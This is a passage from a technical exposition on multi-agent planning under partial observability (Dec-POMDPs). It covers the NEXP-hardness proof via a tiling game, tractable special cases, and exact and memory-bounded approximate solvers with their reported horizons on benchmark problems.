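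Without the limit on the horizon, a short problem description could require a plan too long to write down even in exponential time, as with POMDPs.

Teams are harder than single agents because every problem in NEXP can be efficiently translated into a problem for two agents, as the other half of the proof shows. The check can't explain the difference, since it also works for a single agent.

### A tiling puzzle for two agents

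To show that planning for two agents is NEXP-hard, it is enough to translate one NEXP-complete problem into a two-agent Dec-POMDP, and Bernstein and colleagues chose tiling. Each tiling puzzle has a square board of side n, a set of tile types, and two lists of allowed pairs, one for tiles side by side and one for tiles above each other. Tile type 0 must go in a particular corner, and there are unlimited tiles of every type. The problem is to decide whether the board can be filled under these rules.

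The puzzle is hard because a short description can specify a huge board. The number 1,024 takes 11 binary digits, but a 1,024-by-1,024 board has over a million squares, and three tile types can fill it in about 10^500,000 ways.

The first version of the proof, which Bernstein and colleagues published in 2000, turns this puzzle into a simple game. The environment draws two squares at random. It tells agent 1 only the first and agent 2 only the second, and each agent names a tile for its own square. The team gets −1 if the answers break any of these rules, and 0 otherwise:

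- if the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same;
- if agent 1 has the special corner, it must name tile 0;
- if agent 2's square is next to agent 1's on the right, the two tiles must be an allowed horizontal pair;
- if agent 2's square is directly below agent 1's, they must be an allowed vertical pair.

If a correct tiling exists, the agents can agree on it in advance and always get 0. Conversely, suppose some joint policy always gets 0. Each agent's policy assigns a tile to every square it might receive, so it defines a complete tiling. Any square can come up for both agents at once, so the two tilings must be identical. Any pair of neighbouring squares can come up too, so this shared tiling must follow all the rules. Any mistake gives the team some chance of −1, a loss it can't make up because no reward is positive. The best expected reward is therefore 0 if the puzzle has a solution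 and negative if it doesn't.

The argument depends on each agent knowing only its own square. Allen (2015) points out in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that agents who knew both squares could pretend to have a tiling when none exists. They could name the same prearranged tile whenever the squares matched. For neighbouring squares, they could name any allowed pair of the right kind, whether or not it fitted into a complete tiling. An agent that sees only its own square can't do this, because its answer has to fit whatever the other agent might be saying about any nearby square.

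The translation must not be exponentially longer than the puzzle, so the model can't have a separate state for every square, let alone for every pair. The environment therefore reveals the squares one bit at a time and discards each bit afterwards. The state keeps only a few facts about the bits so far, such as whether the two squares' bits have all matched.

Such notes are enough to detect neighbours. Adding 1 to a binary number turns any run of 1s at its right end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the other digits alone. If the environment reveals the digits from right to left, the state only has to record which part of this pattern the comparison has reached.

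### The proof for two agents that jointly see everything

Neither agent can see the running notes, so the game above is a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP. In 2000 Bernstein and colleagues had to add a third agent to extend the result to Dec-MDPs. This agent sees the whole state but has only one action, so it cannot influence anything. With only two agents, a Dec-MDP requires at least one of them to see the notes. But agents that can see how their squares are related before they name their tiles can cheat in the way Allen describes.

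The 2002 proof solves this by having the agents name their tiles first and working out how the squares are related afterwards. It has five phases:

1. Select: the process picks one bit position in each agent's square and fixes the value of that bit. Each agent sees the position and value for the other agent's square, but not for its own.
2. Generate: the process reveals one square to each agent, bit by bit. It uses the two fixed bits, draws the others at random and forgets them.
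3. Query: each agent names a tile, and the state stores both answers.
4. Echo: each agent repeats its square bit by bit. The team gets −1 if an agent gets its fixed bit wrong. Meanwhile, the state records whether the echoed squares are equal or adjacent.
5. Test: the team gets −1 if the stored tiles break a rule for the echoed squares, and 0 otherwise.

Bernstein and colleagues trace one run on a board with side 4. Columns and rows count from 0, and each number is given in binary with its rightmost bit first. Agent 1 receives the square in column 1, row 1, as the bits 1, 0, 1, 0. Agent 2 receives the square in column 2, row 1, as 0, 1, 1, 0. The process stores only agent 1's third bit and agent 2's second. Agent 1 names tile 0, agent 2 names tile 1, and both echo their squares correctly. The echoed bits show that the second square is immediately to the right of the first. Tile 1 is allowed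 to the right of tile 0, so the team's reward is 0. The run takes 12 steps. In general the game takes 4 log₂ n + 4 steps, which is only 44 for the board with a million squares.

A joint policy with an expected reward of 0 must echo every bit truthfully. The agents might try to avoid the test by echoing false squares that are far apart, but neither agent knows which of its own bits the process has stored, so any false bit risks a reward of −1.

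The agents might also try to use the one bit that each sees of the other's square. In the example, agent 1 sees that agent 2's second bit is 1 while its own is 0, so it knows that the squares differ. An agent that knows this need not name the same tile as its partner. But when the bits match, the squares may be the same, in which case the two answers must agree.

This is enough to force a single tiling. Suppose agent 1 has the same square in two situations and sees a matching bit in each. In both, agent 2 might also have that square and see a matching bit, and it can't tell the two situations apart. Agent 2 must then give the same answer in both, and agent 1 has to agree with it, so agent 1 must name the same tile both times. The matching cases therefore define one tile for every square. Neighbouring squares share a row or column number and so have at least one bit in common, so the process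 can give both agents a matching bit and then test the pair. If the tiling broke a rule anywhere, the team would have some chance of getting −1.

### What the theorem rules out

No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, even with two agents. This is proven unconditionally, because P is known to differ from NEXP. No such proof exists for POMDPs, because no one has ruled out that P equals PSPACE.

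If EXP differs from NEXP, solving a Dec-POMDP takes more than exponential time in the worst case. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P differs from NP. Any problem in NEXP can be turned into one in NP by padding its inputs with meaningless symbols until they are exponentially longer, because checking a solution then takes only polynomial time relative to the padded input. If P were equal to NP, a computer could solve the padded problem in polynomial time, which is exponential time for the original, so EXP and NEXP would be the same.

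Even if EXP and NEXP were equal, solving a Dec-POMDP would still take exponential or nearly exponential time in the worst case.

### What a third agent adds

Adding a second agent with private information raises the complexity class, and adding more teammates leaves it unchanged. The class can't fall as the team grows, because the extra members could have only one action each and affect nothing.

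This can understate how much harder planning gets with more agents. Complexity classes measure time against the length of the input, which grows exponentially with the number of agents because it includes tables with entries for every joint action. If every agent could see the full state, planning would be in P, but the time would still be bounded only by a polynomial in that exponential length.

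A more compact description makes this difficulty visible. Suppose each agent makes one decision, setting a variable in a logical formula to true or false, and the team earns a point for every true clause. A list of the clauses describes the reward without a table of 2^N entries. Finding the best joint action is then NP-hard, even though there is only one step and nothing to observe. With the full table as input, the same problem would count as easy, because the computer could just look for the largest entry.

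Adding opponents can raise the complexity class further. Allen describes a 2008 result by Goldsmith and Mundhenk on two competing teams with at least two agents each. They asked whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the second team does. This problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing and checking in exponential time if it could also get immediate answers to questions in NP. Allen found the same complexity when the second team also requires a positive expected reward for itself, and his result holds for teams of any size.

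### Approximate answers and endless problems

Settling for a nearly optimal joint policy doesn't avoid the difficulty in general, although such a policy is easy to find in the simpler version of the tiling game. Suppose that both agents name tile 0 whatever squares they receive. They can break a rule only if agent 2's square is just to the right of agent 1's or just below it. On a grid with a side of 1,024, this happens about twice in a million games, so their expected reward is at worst about −0.000002. This is very close to the maximum of 0, even though the policy doesn't depend on the puzzle.

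But the modeller can make the rewards as large as necessary. Any flaw in the agents' tilings loses them a point with probability at least 1/n⁴, or about one in a trillion on this board. If the modeller multiplies every reward by 2n⁴, the best expected reward is still 0 when the puzzle has a solution, and −2 or lower when it doesn't. An algorithm that always found a joint policy whose value is within 1 of the best would therefore reveal which puzzles have solutions. The multiplier takes only 42 binary digits to write, so the problem's description hardly grows. This argument works for any error of fixed size, but not for an error defined as a percentage of the reward range.

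In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), Rabinovich and colleagues modelled agents as multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a questioner with limited computing time interrogates several provers who can't talk to one another and checks their answers for inconsistencies. The tiling game has much the same structure. The paper shows that approximation can't lower certain complexity bounds for coordinating agents. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004), cite it as showing that even approximating the best joint policy of a Dec-MDP is NEXP-complete.

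If the horizon is infinite, the problem becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question correctly in every case. This is true even with one agent. A Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP, and Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several ways of adding up the rewards.

A planner can still find near-optimal solutions if the rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps can change the total by at most 0.01, so a planner can ignore it. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an algorithm that comes within any chosen error of the optimum using finite time and memory, but a finite amount can still be impractically large. In the tiger problem, one agent's policy tree for 66 steps has about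 7 × 10¹⁹ nodes.

### Restrictions that help and restrictions that don't

Many real teams interact less than the two agents in the tiling game, so researchers have looked for restricted problems that are easier. Often each agent has its own local state, such as its position, and the world state combines all the local states, perhaps with features the agents share. Transitions are independent if an agent's next local state doesn't depend on the other agents' local states or actions. Observations are independent if an agent's observations don't depend on these either. Rewards are independent if the team does best when each agent maximises its own reward, for example because the team reward is the sum of the agents' rewards.

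The table gives the worst-case complexity of several kinds of finite-horizon Dec-MDP. The results come from Goldman and Zilberstein and from Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control* (2009).

| Type of Dec-MDP | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Transitions, observations and rewards all independent | P-complete |
| Transitions and observations independent, joint reward | NP-complete |
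| The same, with one goal state and equal costs for all actions | P-complete |
| Only rewards independent | NEXP-complete |
| Rewards independent, agents affect each other only through certain events | NEXP-complete |
| Rewards independent, agents affect only which actions others can take | NEXP-complete |

Goldman and Zilberstein illustrate the NP-complete case with two robots that have to meet somewhere on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot always knows its own position but can't see the other, and neither affects how the other moves. Robot 1's earlier positions therefore give it no information about where robot 2 is now. It can predict that only from robot 2's policy and the number of steps so far, so it can choose its moves from its own current position and the time alone.

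That makes the policies much smaller. On a 10 × 10 grid with 20 steps, a policy is a table with 2,000 entries, while a full policy tree would have about 10³⁸ nodes. A computer can check a pair of such tables in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It can't be much easier in general, because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in the 1980s that even a simple decision by two separate agents can be NP-hard. But if there is only one possible meeting place and every move costs the same, each robot can take its own best route there, and the problem is in P.

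The result for robots that have to meet depends on each robot knowing its own local state. If the robots' sensors are unreliable, they may again have to remember their whole histories. Goldman and Zilberstein left the complexity of that case open.

Independent rewards do much less to make the problem easier than independent transitions and observations. Allen and Zilberstein show this by adapting the tiling game so that each agent has a separate reward. If agent 1's answer changes agent 2's local state, agent 2's own reward can still depend on whether the two answers fit together. The agents then need a consistent tiling, as before.

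Even very limited interaction between two agents can make the worst case intractable. Allen and Zilberstein give the example of two people who ignore each other except that they share a rowboat for crossing a stream. If one rows across, the other no longer can. Problems of this type are NEXP-complete in general, as are problems in which one agent can't finish a task until another has completed an earlier part of it. However, Allen and Zilberstein found that the second type is in NP if the number of such dependencies grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states.

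Communication helps if it carries no penalty and reveals the whole state, since the team can then plan as a single MDP agent. Goldman and Zilberstein found that if sending messages reduces the team's reward, allowing communication doesn't make any of the classes they studied easier to solve in the worst case.

### Worst cases and typical problems

A problem class is NEXP-complete because of its hardest members. The tiling game is unusual in that almost every bit an agent receives can affect which tile it should name, so the agent can safely forget very little. In the tiger problem, by contrast, opposite growls cancel out and the same action is best after many different histories.

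The theorem also depends on the horizon growing with the size of the problem. If the horizon is always three steps, each policy tree has only 1 + |O| + |O|² nodes. For a fixed number of agents, checking a joint policy then takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

Problems with event-based interactions and problems with shared actions, like the rowboat, are both NEXP-complete, but Allen and Zilberstein point out that specialised methods had already solved interesting examples of each in a reasonable time. They call the difficulty of the average case a vital open problem. It is hard to study because it is often unclear what an average planning problem would be.

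## Exact algorithms and the sizes they reach

An exact algorithm for a Dec-POMDP finds a joint policy and proves that no other is better. In the team tiger problem, brute force can do this for three steps, and the best exact algorithm has done it for twelve. The number of joint policies for twelve steps has 3,908 digits, so the algorithm has to rule out almost all of them without evaluating each one.

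Dynamic programming builds policy trees backwards from the last step and discards useless ones. Multi-agent A∗ searches forwards from the first step, guided by optimistic bounds. Occupancy-state methods turn the planner's task into a single-agent problem. All three still include some computation that grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the standard test problems have only two agents.

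### Pruning trees from the last step backwards

The dynamic programming method that Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein published in 2004 extends single-agent pruning to several agents. It starts with one-step trees, one for each action, and then repeats these steps until the trees are long enough:

1. For each agent, build every tree that is one step longer, by choosing a first action and attaching one of the agent's surviving trees to each observation. If m trees have survived, this gives |A| × m^|O| new ones.
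2. Compute a value vector for each new tree. It has one entry for every state and every combination of trees that the other agents might follow.
3. Remove a tree if another tree, or a random mixture of other trees, is worth at least as much in every entry. A linear programme can check this.
4. Go through the agents again until nobody has a tree to remove. Removing one agent's trees deletes entries from the other agents' vectors, which can make more of their trees removable.

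At the end, the planner picks the combination of trees with the highest value for the starting distribution. At least one optimal joint policy always remains, because replacing a removed tree with its substitute never lowers the team's value.

In the team tiger problem, the first round removes nothing, since each action is best under some belief about the tiger and the partner. The second round builds 27 trees per agent, some of them redundant. One redundant tree is "open the left door, then listen after a growl on the left, or open the right door after a growl on the right". The growl after opening a door is random, so this tree is worth the same in every case as an equal mixture of two trees that ignore the growl, one with listening as the second action and the other with opening the right door. Removing such trees leaves 15, so the third round builds at most 3 × 15² = 675 trees per agent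 instead of 2,187.

Seuken and Zilberstein report results for the broadcast channel problem, where two agents share a channel and their messages collide if both send in the same step. At horizon 4, pruning left each agent with 300 trees out of a possible 32,768. The algorithm then ran out of memory. With two observations, the next round would build 2 × 300² = 180,000 trees per agent, or about 32 billion pairs. Storing a value for each pair in each of the four states would take about a terabyte.

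The number of agents has its largest effect on the size of the value vectors. The planner builds each agent's trees separately, so that work grows only linearly with N, but each vector has |S| × m^(N−1) entries. With m = 300 trees per agent and |S| = 4 states, a vector has 1,200 entries for two agents, 360,000 for three and 32 billion for five. If the agents are interchangeable, the planner can shorten the vectors by counting how many agents follow each tree, as Karabulut and Braun do.

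Working backwards also wastes computation on situations that never arise, because the algorithm does not use the starting distribution until the end. Amato and colleagues describe later versions that build fewer trees by checking which situations the team can reach, or that store the policies in compressed form.

### Searching forwards with optimistic bounds

Multi-agent A∗ (MAA∗), which Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein introduced in 2005, plans forward from the starting distribution. It searches through partial joint policies, which specify what every agent does for the first few steps. It scores each one by adding the expected reward from those steps to an upper bound on the reward from the remaining steps. It then extends the partial policy with the highest score by one step in every possible way. The search can stop when a complete joint policy has the highest score, because no other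 policy can do better.

The bounds come from easier problems in which the agents know more than they really do. Suppose the tiger problem has three steps and both agents start by opening the left door, for an expected reward of −15. If they could see the tiger from then on, they would earn 20 at each remaining step, for a total of 25. The best complete policy is worth 5.19, so this bound is too loose to rule out that start. If the agents could instead only share the growls they hear, the last two steps would be worth at most 10.8 and the total would be at most −4.2, which is low enough to rule it out. Computing this tighter bound requires solving a POMDP, which is harder than solving the MDP that gives the looser one.

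Extending a partial policy is the expensive step. If each agent has received t observations, it can have |O|^t histories, and the planner has to choose an action for each history of each agent. There are

$$|A|^{\,N|O|^t}$$

ways to do this. Seuken and Zilberstein report that MAA∗ evaluated 26,415 pairs of policies for three steps of the tiger problem and 344 million for four, compared with 4.8 million and 2.1 × 10¹⁴ for brute force. They argued in 2005 that five steps were infeasible however good the bounds were. Extending even one four-step policy in every way gives 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, joint policies, and they thought the search would almost always have to do this at least once. They concluded that looking for tighter bounds was no longer worth the effort.

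That was too pessimistic, because the search doesn't have to treat every history separately. In 2009 Oliehoek and colleagues added clustering, which merges two of an agent's histories if they lead to the same belief about the state and the other agents' histories. The agent can then act the same way after both without reducing the expected reward. In the tiger problem, clustering merges "left, right" with "right, left". Clustering has the following effect if both agents have only listened so far.

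| Step | Histories per agent | Ways to extend one partial policy | Clusters per agent | Ways after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81 | 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 4 | 6,561 | 3 | 729 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 million | 4 | 6,561 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 5 | 59,049 |
| 6 | 32 | 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 | 531,441 |

Clustering made five steps solvable. But the number of agents, N, is still in the exponent, so a third agent would raise the last figure in the table from 531,441 to 387 million.

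In 2011 Spaan and colleagues added incremental expansion, which uses a second A∗ search inside the main one to create the extensions one at a time, starting with the most promising. The resulting algorithm, GMAA∗-ICE, was the first to solve six steps. Its tightest bound assumes that the agents share their observations one step late, and computing it involves a factor of |A|^(N|O|). In the Mars rover problem, where two rovers have six actions and eight observations each, this factor is 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion.

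### Choosing one action at a time

*Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) presents RS-MAA∗, which reduces each search step to choosing one action for one agent and one cluster of histories, then moves to the next cluster. Each partial policy therefore has only |A| extensions, but the search needs many more steps to complete a policy.

For the third step of the tiger problem, the planner has to choose actions for eight histories, four for each agent. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, count 24 candidates for this step, compared with 6,561 in the original search. This is the best case, in which the bounds always point to the right action. The search space still contains the same complete joint policies, and with loose bounds the search backtracks repeatedly. In a small four-step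 grid problem that Koops (2024) reports in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, the small-step search with the MDP bound extended more than 10 million partial policies and took 214 seconds, while GMAA∗-ICE took 5 seconds with the same bound.

RS-MAA∗ therefore needs tight bounds. To compute them, it assumes that the agents share everything they have observed in the first few steps, usually three, and then go back to acting separately. This leaves a shorter Dec-POMDP for each shared belief, on which the algorithm runs recursively. Each recursive run can stop early, usually after 200 extensions, because the highest total on its list is always a valid upper bound. The algorithm stores the results because the same belief often comes up again with the same number of steps left.

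This works particularly well for the tiger problem. Once an agent has opened a door, earlier growls give no information about where the tiger is now, so letting the agents share them makes the bound only slightly too high. The algorithm took 2 seconds for eight steps. Without the limit on extensions it took 31 seconds, and without clustering it ran out of memory.

Adding an agent to RS-MAA∗ adds more choices at each step but doesn't multiply the number of ways to extend a partial policy. The exponential growth is now mostly in computing the bounds. If N agents share their first three observations, there are |O|^(3N) possible combinations, each with its own shorter problem. With two possible observations per agent, that is 64 problems for two agents and 32,768 for five, though in the tiger problem most of them repeat. In the worst case, the search must also go through exponentially many joint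 policies.

### Planning over occupancy states

A single agent can plan with beliefs, but agents acting separately have no shared belief to use. Dibangoye and colleagues instead use the occupancy state, ξ, which is the probability distribution over combinations of a state and the agents' histories. The planner can calculate this distribution because it has chosen every policy so far.

At each step the planner chooses a joint decision rule δ, which gives every agent an action for each history it might have. The new occupancy state is

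$$\xi^{\delta}(s', \bar o\,o) = \sum_{s} \xi(s,\bar o)\,P(s' \mid s, \delta(\bar o))\,P(o \mid s', \delta(\bar o))$$

In the tiger problem, the occupancy state has eight entries after both agents have listened once. Four of them cover a tiger on the left. The probability is 0.361 that the tiger is there and both agents heard it on the left, 0.064 that only agent 1 did, 0.064 that only agent 2 did, and 0.011 that both heard it on the right. The other four entries are the same with left and right swapped.

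This calculation leaves nothing to chance, because the planner receives no observations while it plans. Its problem is therefore an MDP with deterministic transitions. With t steps left, the best value is

$$V_t(\xi) = \max_{\delta}\Big[\sum_{s,\bar o}\xi(s,\bar o)\,R(s,\delta(\bar o)) + V_{t-1}(\xi^{\delta})\Big]$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates the theorem that solving the MDP over occupancy states also solves the original Dec-POMDP. As in a POMDP, the value function is the maximum of a set of linear functions, with one for each way to finish the plan. A plan evaluated at one occupancy state therefore also gives a lower bound on the value of every other.

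Dibangoye and colleagues use this in feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI). The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value and explores the occupancy states that could bring them closer together. It stops when the bounds for the starting distribution are within a chosen error of each other, so its solution is within that error of optimal.

Adding agents increases both the size of the occupancy state and the number of joint decision rules. After t observations, the occupancy state has up to |S||O|^(Nt) entries, and there are |A|^(N|O|^t) joint decision rules to choose from, the same number as in MAA∗. Integer programming can often find the best rule without listing them all, and merging equivalent histories makes the occupancy state much smaller. After nine rounds of listening in the tiger problem, merging reduces the occupancy state from 524,288 entries to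 200 for two agents, and from 7 × 10¹³ to 200,000 for five.

According to its published results, FB-HSVI came within 0.01 of the optimal value for ten steps of box pushing, the Mars rovers and two grid problems. Koops and colleagues acknowledge that RS-MAA∗ cannot reach ten steps on those problems. However, at least one of the results seems to be wrong, because FB-HSVI's value for box pushing was 223.74 and Koops later found a joint policy worth 224.28. One possible reason is that FB-HSVI uses only a window of recent history. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) points out that this gives worse policies when something important happened earlier.

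### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

The planner can also choose the agents' decision rules one after another, even though the agents will act at the same time. It chooses agent 1's rule, adds the resulting actions to the occupancy state, and then chooses agent 2's rule. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) prove in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* that this preserves optimality.

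The planner evaluates each rule for agent 1 together with agent 2's best response to it, so it can find the plan in which both agents listen. Improving one agent's policy at a time instead holds agent 2's rule fixed while choosing agent 1's, and it can get stuck on a plan where both agents open the same door whatever they hear.

When the planner has only one agent's rule to choose, it can pick the best action for each of that agent's histories separately, for any given linear piece of the value function. This takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, while choosing all the rules together can take doubly exponential time. But the planner has N times as many steps to plan, and the occupancy state itself grows exponentially with N.

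*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) carries the same idea over to games between two opponents.

### How far exact solvers get

The table shows the longest horizons for which these algorithms have found a provably optimal joint policy. Most of the figures come from Koops, who allowed each run 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory. The longest broadcast channel result and the GMAA∗-ICE figure for hotel booking come from Koops and colleagues, who allowed an hour.

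| Problem | Agents | States | Actions and observations per agent | Horizon reached by GMAA∗-ICE | Longest horizon | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team tiger | 2 | 2 | 3 and 2 | 6 | 12 | 659 s |
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 4 and 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 s |
| Mars rovers | 2 | 256 | 6 and 8 | 4 | 9 | 122 s |
| 2 × 2 grid | 2 | 16 | 5 and 2 | 4 | 7 | under 1,800 s |
| 3 × 3 grid | 2 | 81 | 5 and 9 | 5 | 7 | under 1,800 s |
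| Firefighting, four houses | 2 | 2,025 | 4 and 2 | 4 | 6 | under 1,800 s |
| Firefighting, three houses | 2 | 432 | 3 and 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 s |
| Recycling robots | 2 | 4 | 3 and 2 | 80 | 1,500 | 112 s |
| Hotel booking | 2 | 16 | 3 and 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 56 s |
| Broadcast channel | 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 900 | 2,000 | 1,342 s |

RS-MAA∗ produced most of the results for the longest horizons. The entries for both grids and for four houses come from a variant that Koops designed to compute upper bounds for long horizons by assuming that the agents see the true state every few steps. On these three problems, the bound was tight enough to prove a policy optimal.

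Six of the problems stop at horizon 12 or earlier, and the other four reach 1,000 or more. These four reach long horizons because the agents have very little to remember. In the recycling problem, each agent has at most two clusters of histories at any step, and in the hotel problem at most four. In the broadcast channel, the best plan never has both agents sending at once, so there are no collisions and the observations are uninformative. With three houses, the firefighters can put out every fire within a few steps, and nothing happens after that.

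Even over twelve steps, the agents in the tiger problem can act optimally by following their three-step plan four times, forgetting what they observed after each run. The optimal twelve-step value is 20.76, exactly four times the three-step value of 5.19. Every optimal value from six to twelve steps is likewise a sum of values for shorter horizons. For these horizons, the solver's contribution was to prove that no other plan earns more.

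These exact values can also be used to check claims about longer horizons. Following the best twelve-step plan and then the best eight-step plan earns 20.76 + 12.22 = 32.98 over twenty steps. The best reported twenty-step value is 28.75 for FB-HSVI, 29.12 for Koops, and 30.37 for Peralez and colleagues, so none of them is optimal.

Al-Husseini and colleagues still described RS-MAA∗ as the best exact algorithm in March 2026. They reran it on a newer computer and solved ten steps of the tiger problem in 271 seconds, about half the time Koops had needed. It ran out of memory on five steps of box pushing, which Koops had solved in 6 seconds with a tighter bound. The new runs didn't extend any of the horizons in the table. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗* (2024) reaches longer horizons with the same kind of search by giving up the guarantee of optimality.

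Al-Husseini and colleagues also solved a version of the tiger problem in which the agents can sometimes share information. With a horizon of ten steps, this version took less than a second to solve, compared with 271 seconds for the original, and the team's value rose from 15.18 to 34.72. The agents, doors and horizon were the same, so the original problem is difficult largely because the agents can't share information.

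### Beyond two agents

All ten problems in the table have two agents, so the results show how exact solvers scale with the horizon but not with the number of agents. Peralez and colleagues did test larger teams, using versions of the standard problems with up to seven agents. They chose the decision rules either for all agents together or one agent at a time, and allowed an hour for each run.

Choosing one agent's rule at a time scaled to larger problems than choosing all the rules together. In the ten-step tiger problem, it produced policies worth 11.29 for three agents, 6.80 for four and 2.41 for five. Choosing the rules together ran out of time in all three cases, and with five agents it finished only the two-step problem. In the recycling problem with seven agents, choosing one rule at a time handled ten steps, while choosing them together ran out of time even at two.

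But these policies are not proven optimal. The algorithm estimates the value at each step with only one linear function, and it sometimes accepts a worse policy to avoid getting stuck. It is guaranteed to approach the optimum eventually, but not necessarily within an hour.

In the tiger problem with five agents, the reported value is 3.84 for four steps but −5.43 for eight. The eight-step plan is clearly not optimal, because the agents could earn at least 7.68 by following the four-step plan, forgetting what they had heard, and then following either the same plan or its mirror image.

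## Approximate planning for teams

The best exact solver can plan at most five steps of the box-pushing problem. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗* reports a 100-step plan for the same problem, with a value within 1% of a proven upper bound. Guaranteeing a near-optimal joint policy is itself NEXP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently on every problem. Approximate methods reduce computation by keeping only a few policy trees at each step, changing one agent's policy at a time, or limiting what an agent can remember. The guarantees a method can still provide depend on which simplification it uses.

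### Keeping a few trees per step

Exact dynamic programming runs out of memory because it keeps every tree that might be useful under some belief, and most of those beliefs never come up. In 2007 Seuken and Zilberstein, in *Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs*, fixed the number of trees in advance. Their algorithm keeps m trees per agent and repeats these steps, starting from the end of the plan:

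1. In the backward pass, build every tree that is one step longer, by choosing a first action and attaching one of the m surviving trees to each observation. This gives |A| × m^|O| trees per agent.
2. In the forward pass, follow some simple policy from the start up to the step where the new trees would begin, and compute a belief about the state at that point.
3. Evaluate every combination of new trees, one per agent, at that belief. Keep the best combination and discard the rest.
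4. Repeat the forward pass and the selection with other beliefs until each agent has m trees again.

The simple policy can act at random or as if the agents could see the state. It doesn't have to perform well, because it only has to lead to situations that the team might plausibly be in. The agents won't have the planner's beliefs about the state while acting, but the planner can still use them to compare trees. Once the algorithm has produced a joint policy, it can run again with that policy in the forward pass.

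In the team tiger problem with m = 3, each agent has 3 × 3² = 27 new trees at each step, and the planner evaluates all 729 pairs at three beliefs. The next step again starts from three trees per agent, so it needs the same number of evaluations, for a total of about 217,000 over 100 steps. Longer trees share the shorter ones below them, so each agent stores at most 300 nodes, while a full policy tree for 100 steps has about 10³⁰. Time and memory therefore grow only linearly with the horizon. On the broadcast channel problem, the algorithm planned 100,000 steps within 24 hours.

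The backup in the first step is still exponential in the number of observations, and the number of combinations is exponential in the number of agents as well:

$$\left(|A|\,m^{|O|}\right)^N$$

*Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012) gives an example with two agents, two actions and five observations each, and m = 5, where there are 39,062,500 pairs of trees to evaluate at every step. The table extends this example to more agents and adds three other cases.

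| Case | New trees per agent | Two agents | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, m = 3 | 27 | 729 | 19,683 | 14 million |
| Two actions, five observations, m = 5 | 6,250 | 39 million | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Box pushing, m = 3 | 972 | 944,784 | 918 million | 8.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Box pushing, m = 3, three observations at a time | 108 | 11,664 | 1.3 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |

The last row shows the paper's proposed improvement. A robot that has just turned away from a door is unlikely to see that door next, so the planner needn't optimise for that observation. The improved algorithm ranks the observations by probability at the chosen belief and builds trees with branches for only the few most likely ones. It then fills in each missing branch by trying the available subtrees and keeping the one that performs best. The running time becomes polynomial in the number of observations,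 but only for a fixed number of agents, because ranking the observations alone takes |S||O|^N operations.

Seuken and Zilberstein bound the loss from skipping observations. Let ε be the smallest probability, over all situations, that the next observations are among those the backup considered. The loss is then at most

$$h^2\,(1-\varepsilon)\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$$

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. This is a weak guarantee. Any joint policy at all is within h(R_max − R_min) of the best one, so the bound is informative only if h(1 − ε) is below 1. For a plan of 100 steps, the chosen observations would have to cover more than 99% of the probability in every situation.

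There is no comparable bound on the loss from keeping only m trees. For a single agent, a planner can sample beliefs so densely that every belief is close to a sampled one, and nearby beliefs have similar values. This doesn't work for a team, because each agent's belief also has to cover the other agents' trees, which a planner working backwards hasn't yet chosen.

### Backing up one belief at a time

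The algorithm builds all 972 trees per agent in box pushing and then keeps three. A point-based backup skips the list and looks directly for the best combination at one belief. For a given joint action, the planner only has to decide which surviving tree each agent should follow after each observation. If qᵢ(oᵢ) is that choice, it maximises

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\; V\big(b^{a,o},\, q_1(o_1),\dots,q_N(o_N)\big)$$

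where V is the value of following those trees from the updated belief. In box pushing this comes to ten decisions with three options each, for each of 16 joint actions. The number of possibilities is the same 944,784 as before, but a good optimisation solver can rule out most of them without evaluating them.

The backup can still be hard to compute, because agent 1's choice after an observation has to suit whatever agent 2 might have observed. Each backup is therefore a small team decision of the kind that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed to be NP-hard. The exact backup in *Point-Based Backup for Decentralized POMDPs* (Kumar and Zilberstein, 2010) was up to 100 times as fast as the best earlier one, and the planner could use more than three times as many beliefs. The paper also gives a faster approximate backup that came close to the best choice. Even an exact backup is optimal only for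 one belief and the trees that have survived, so it gives no guarantee for the plan as a whole.

An approximate algorithm can instead keep the guarantee but risk failing to solve the problem. The algorithm in *Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Carlin and Zilberstein, 2007) takes an error bound as input and, if it finds a solution, returns a joint policy within that bound.

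### Improving one agent at a time

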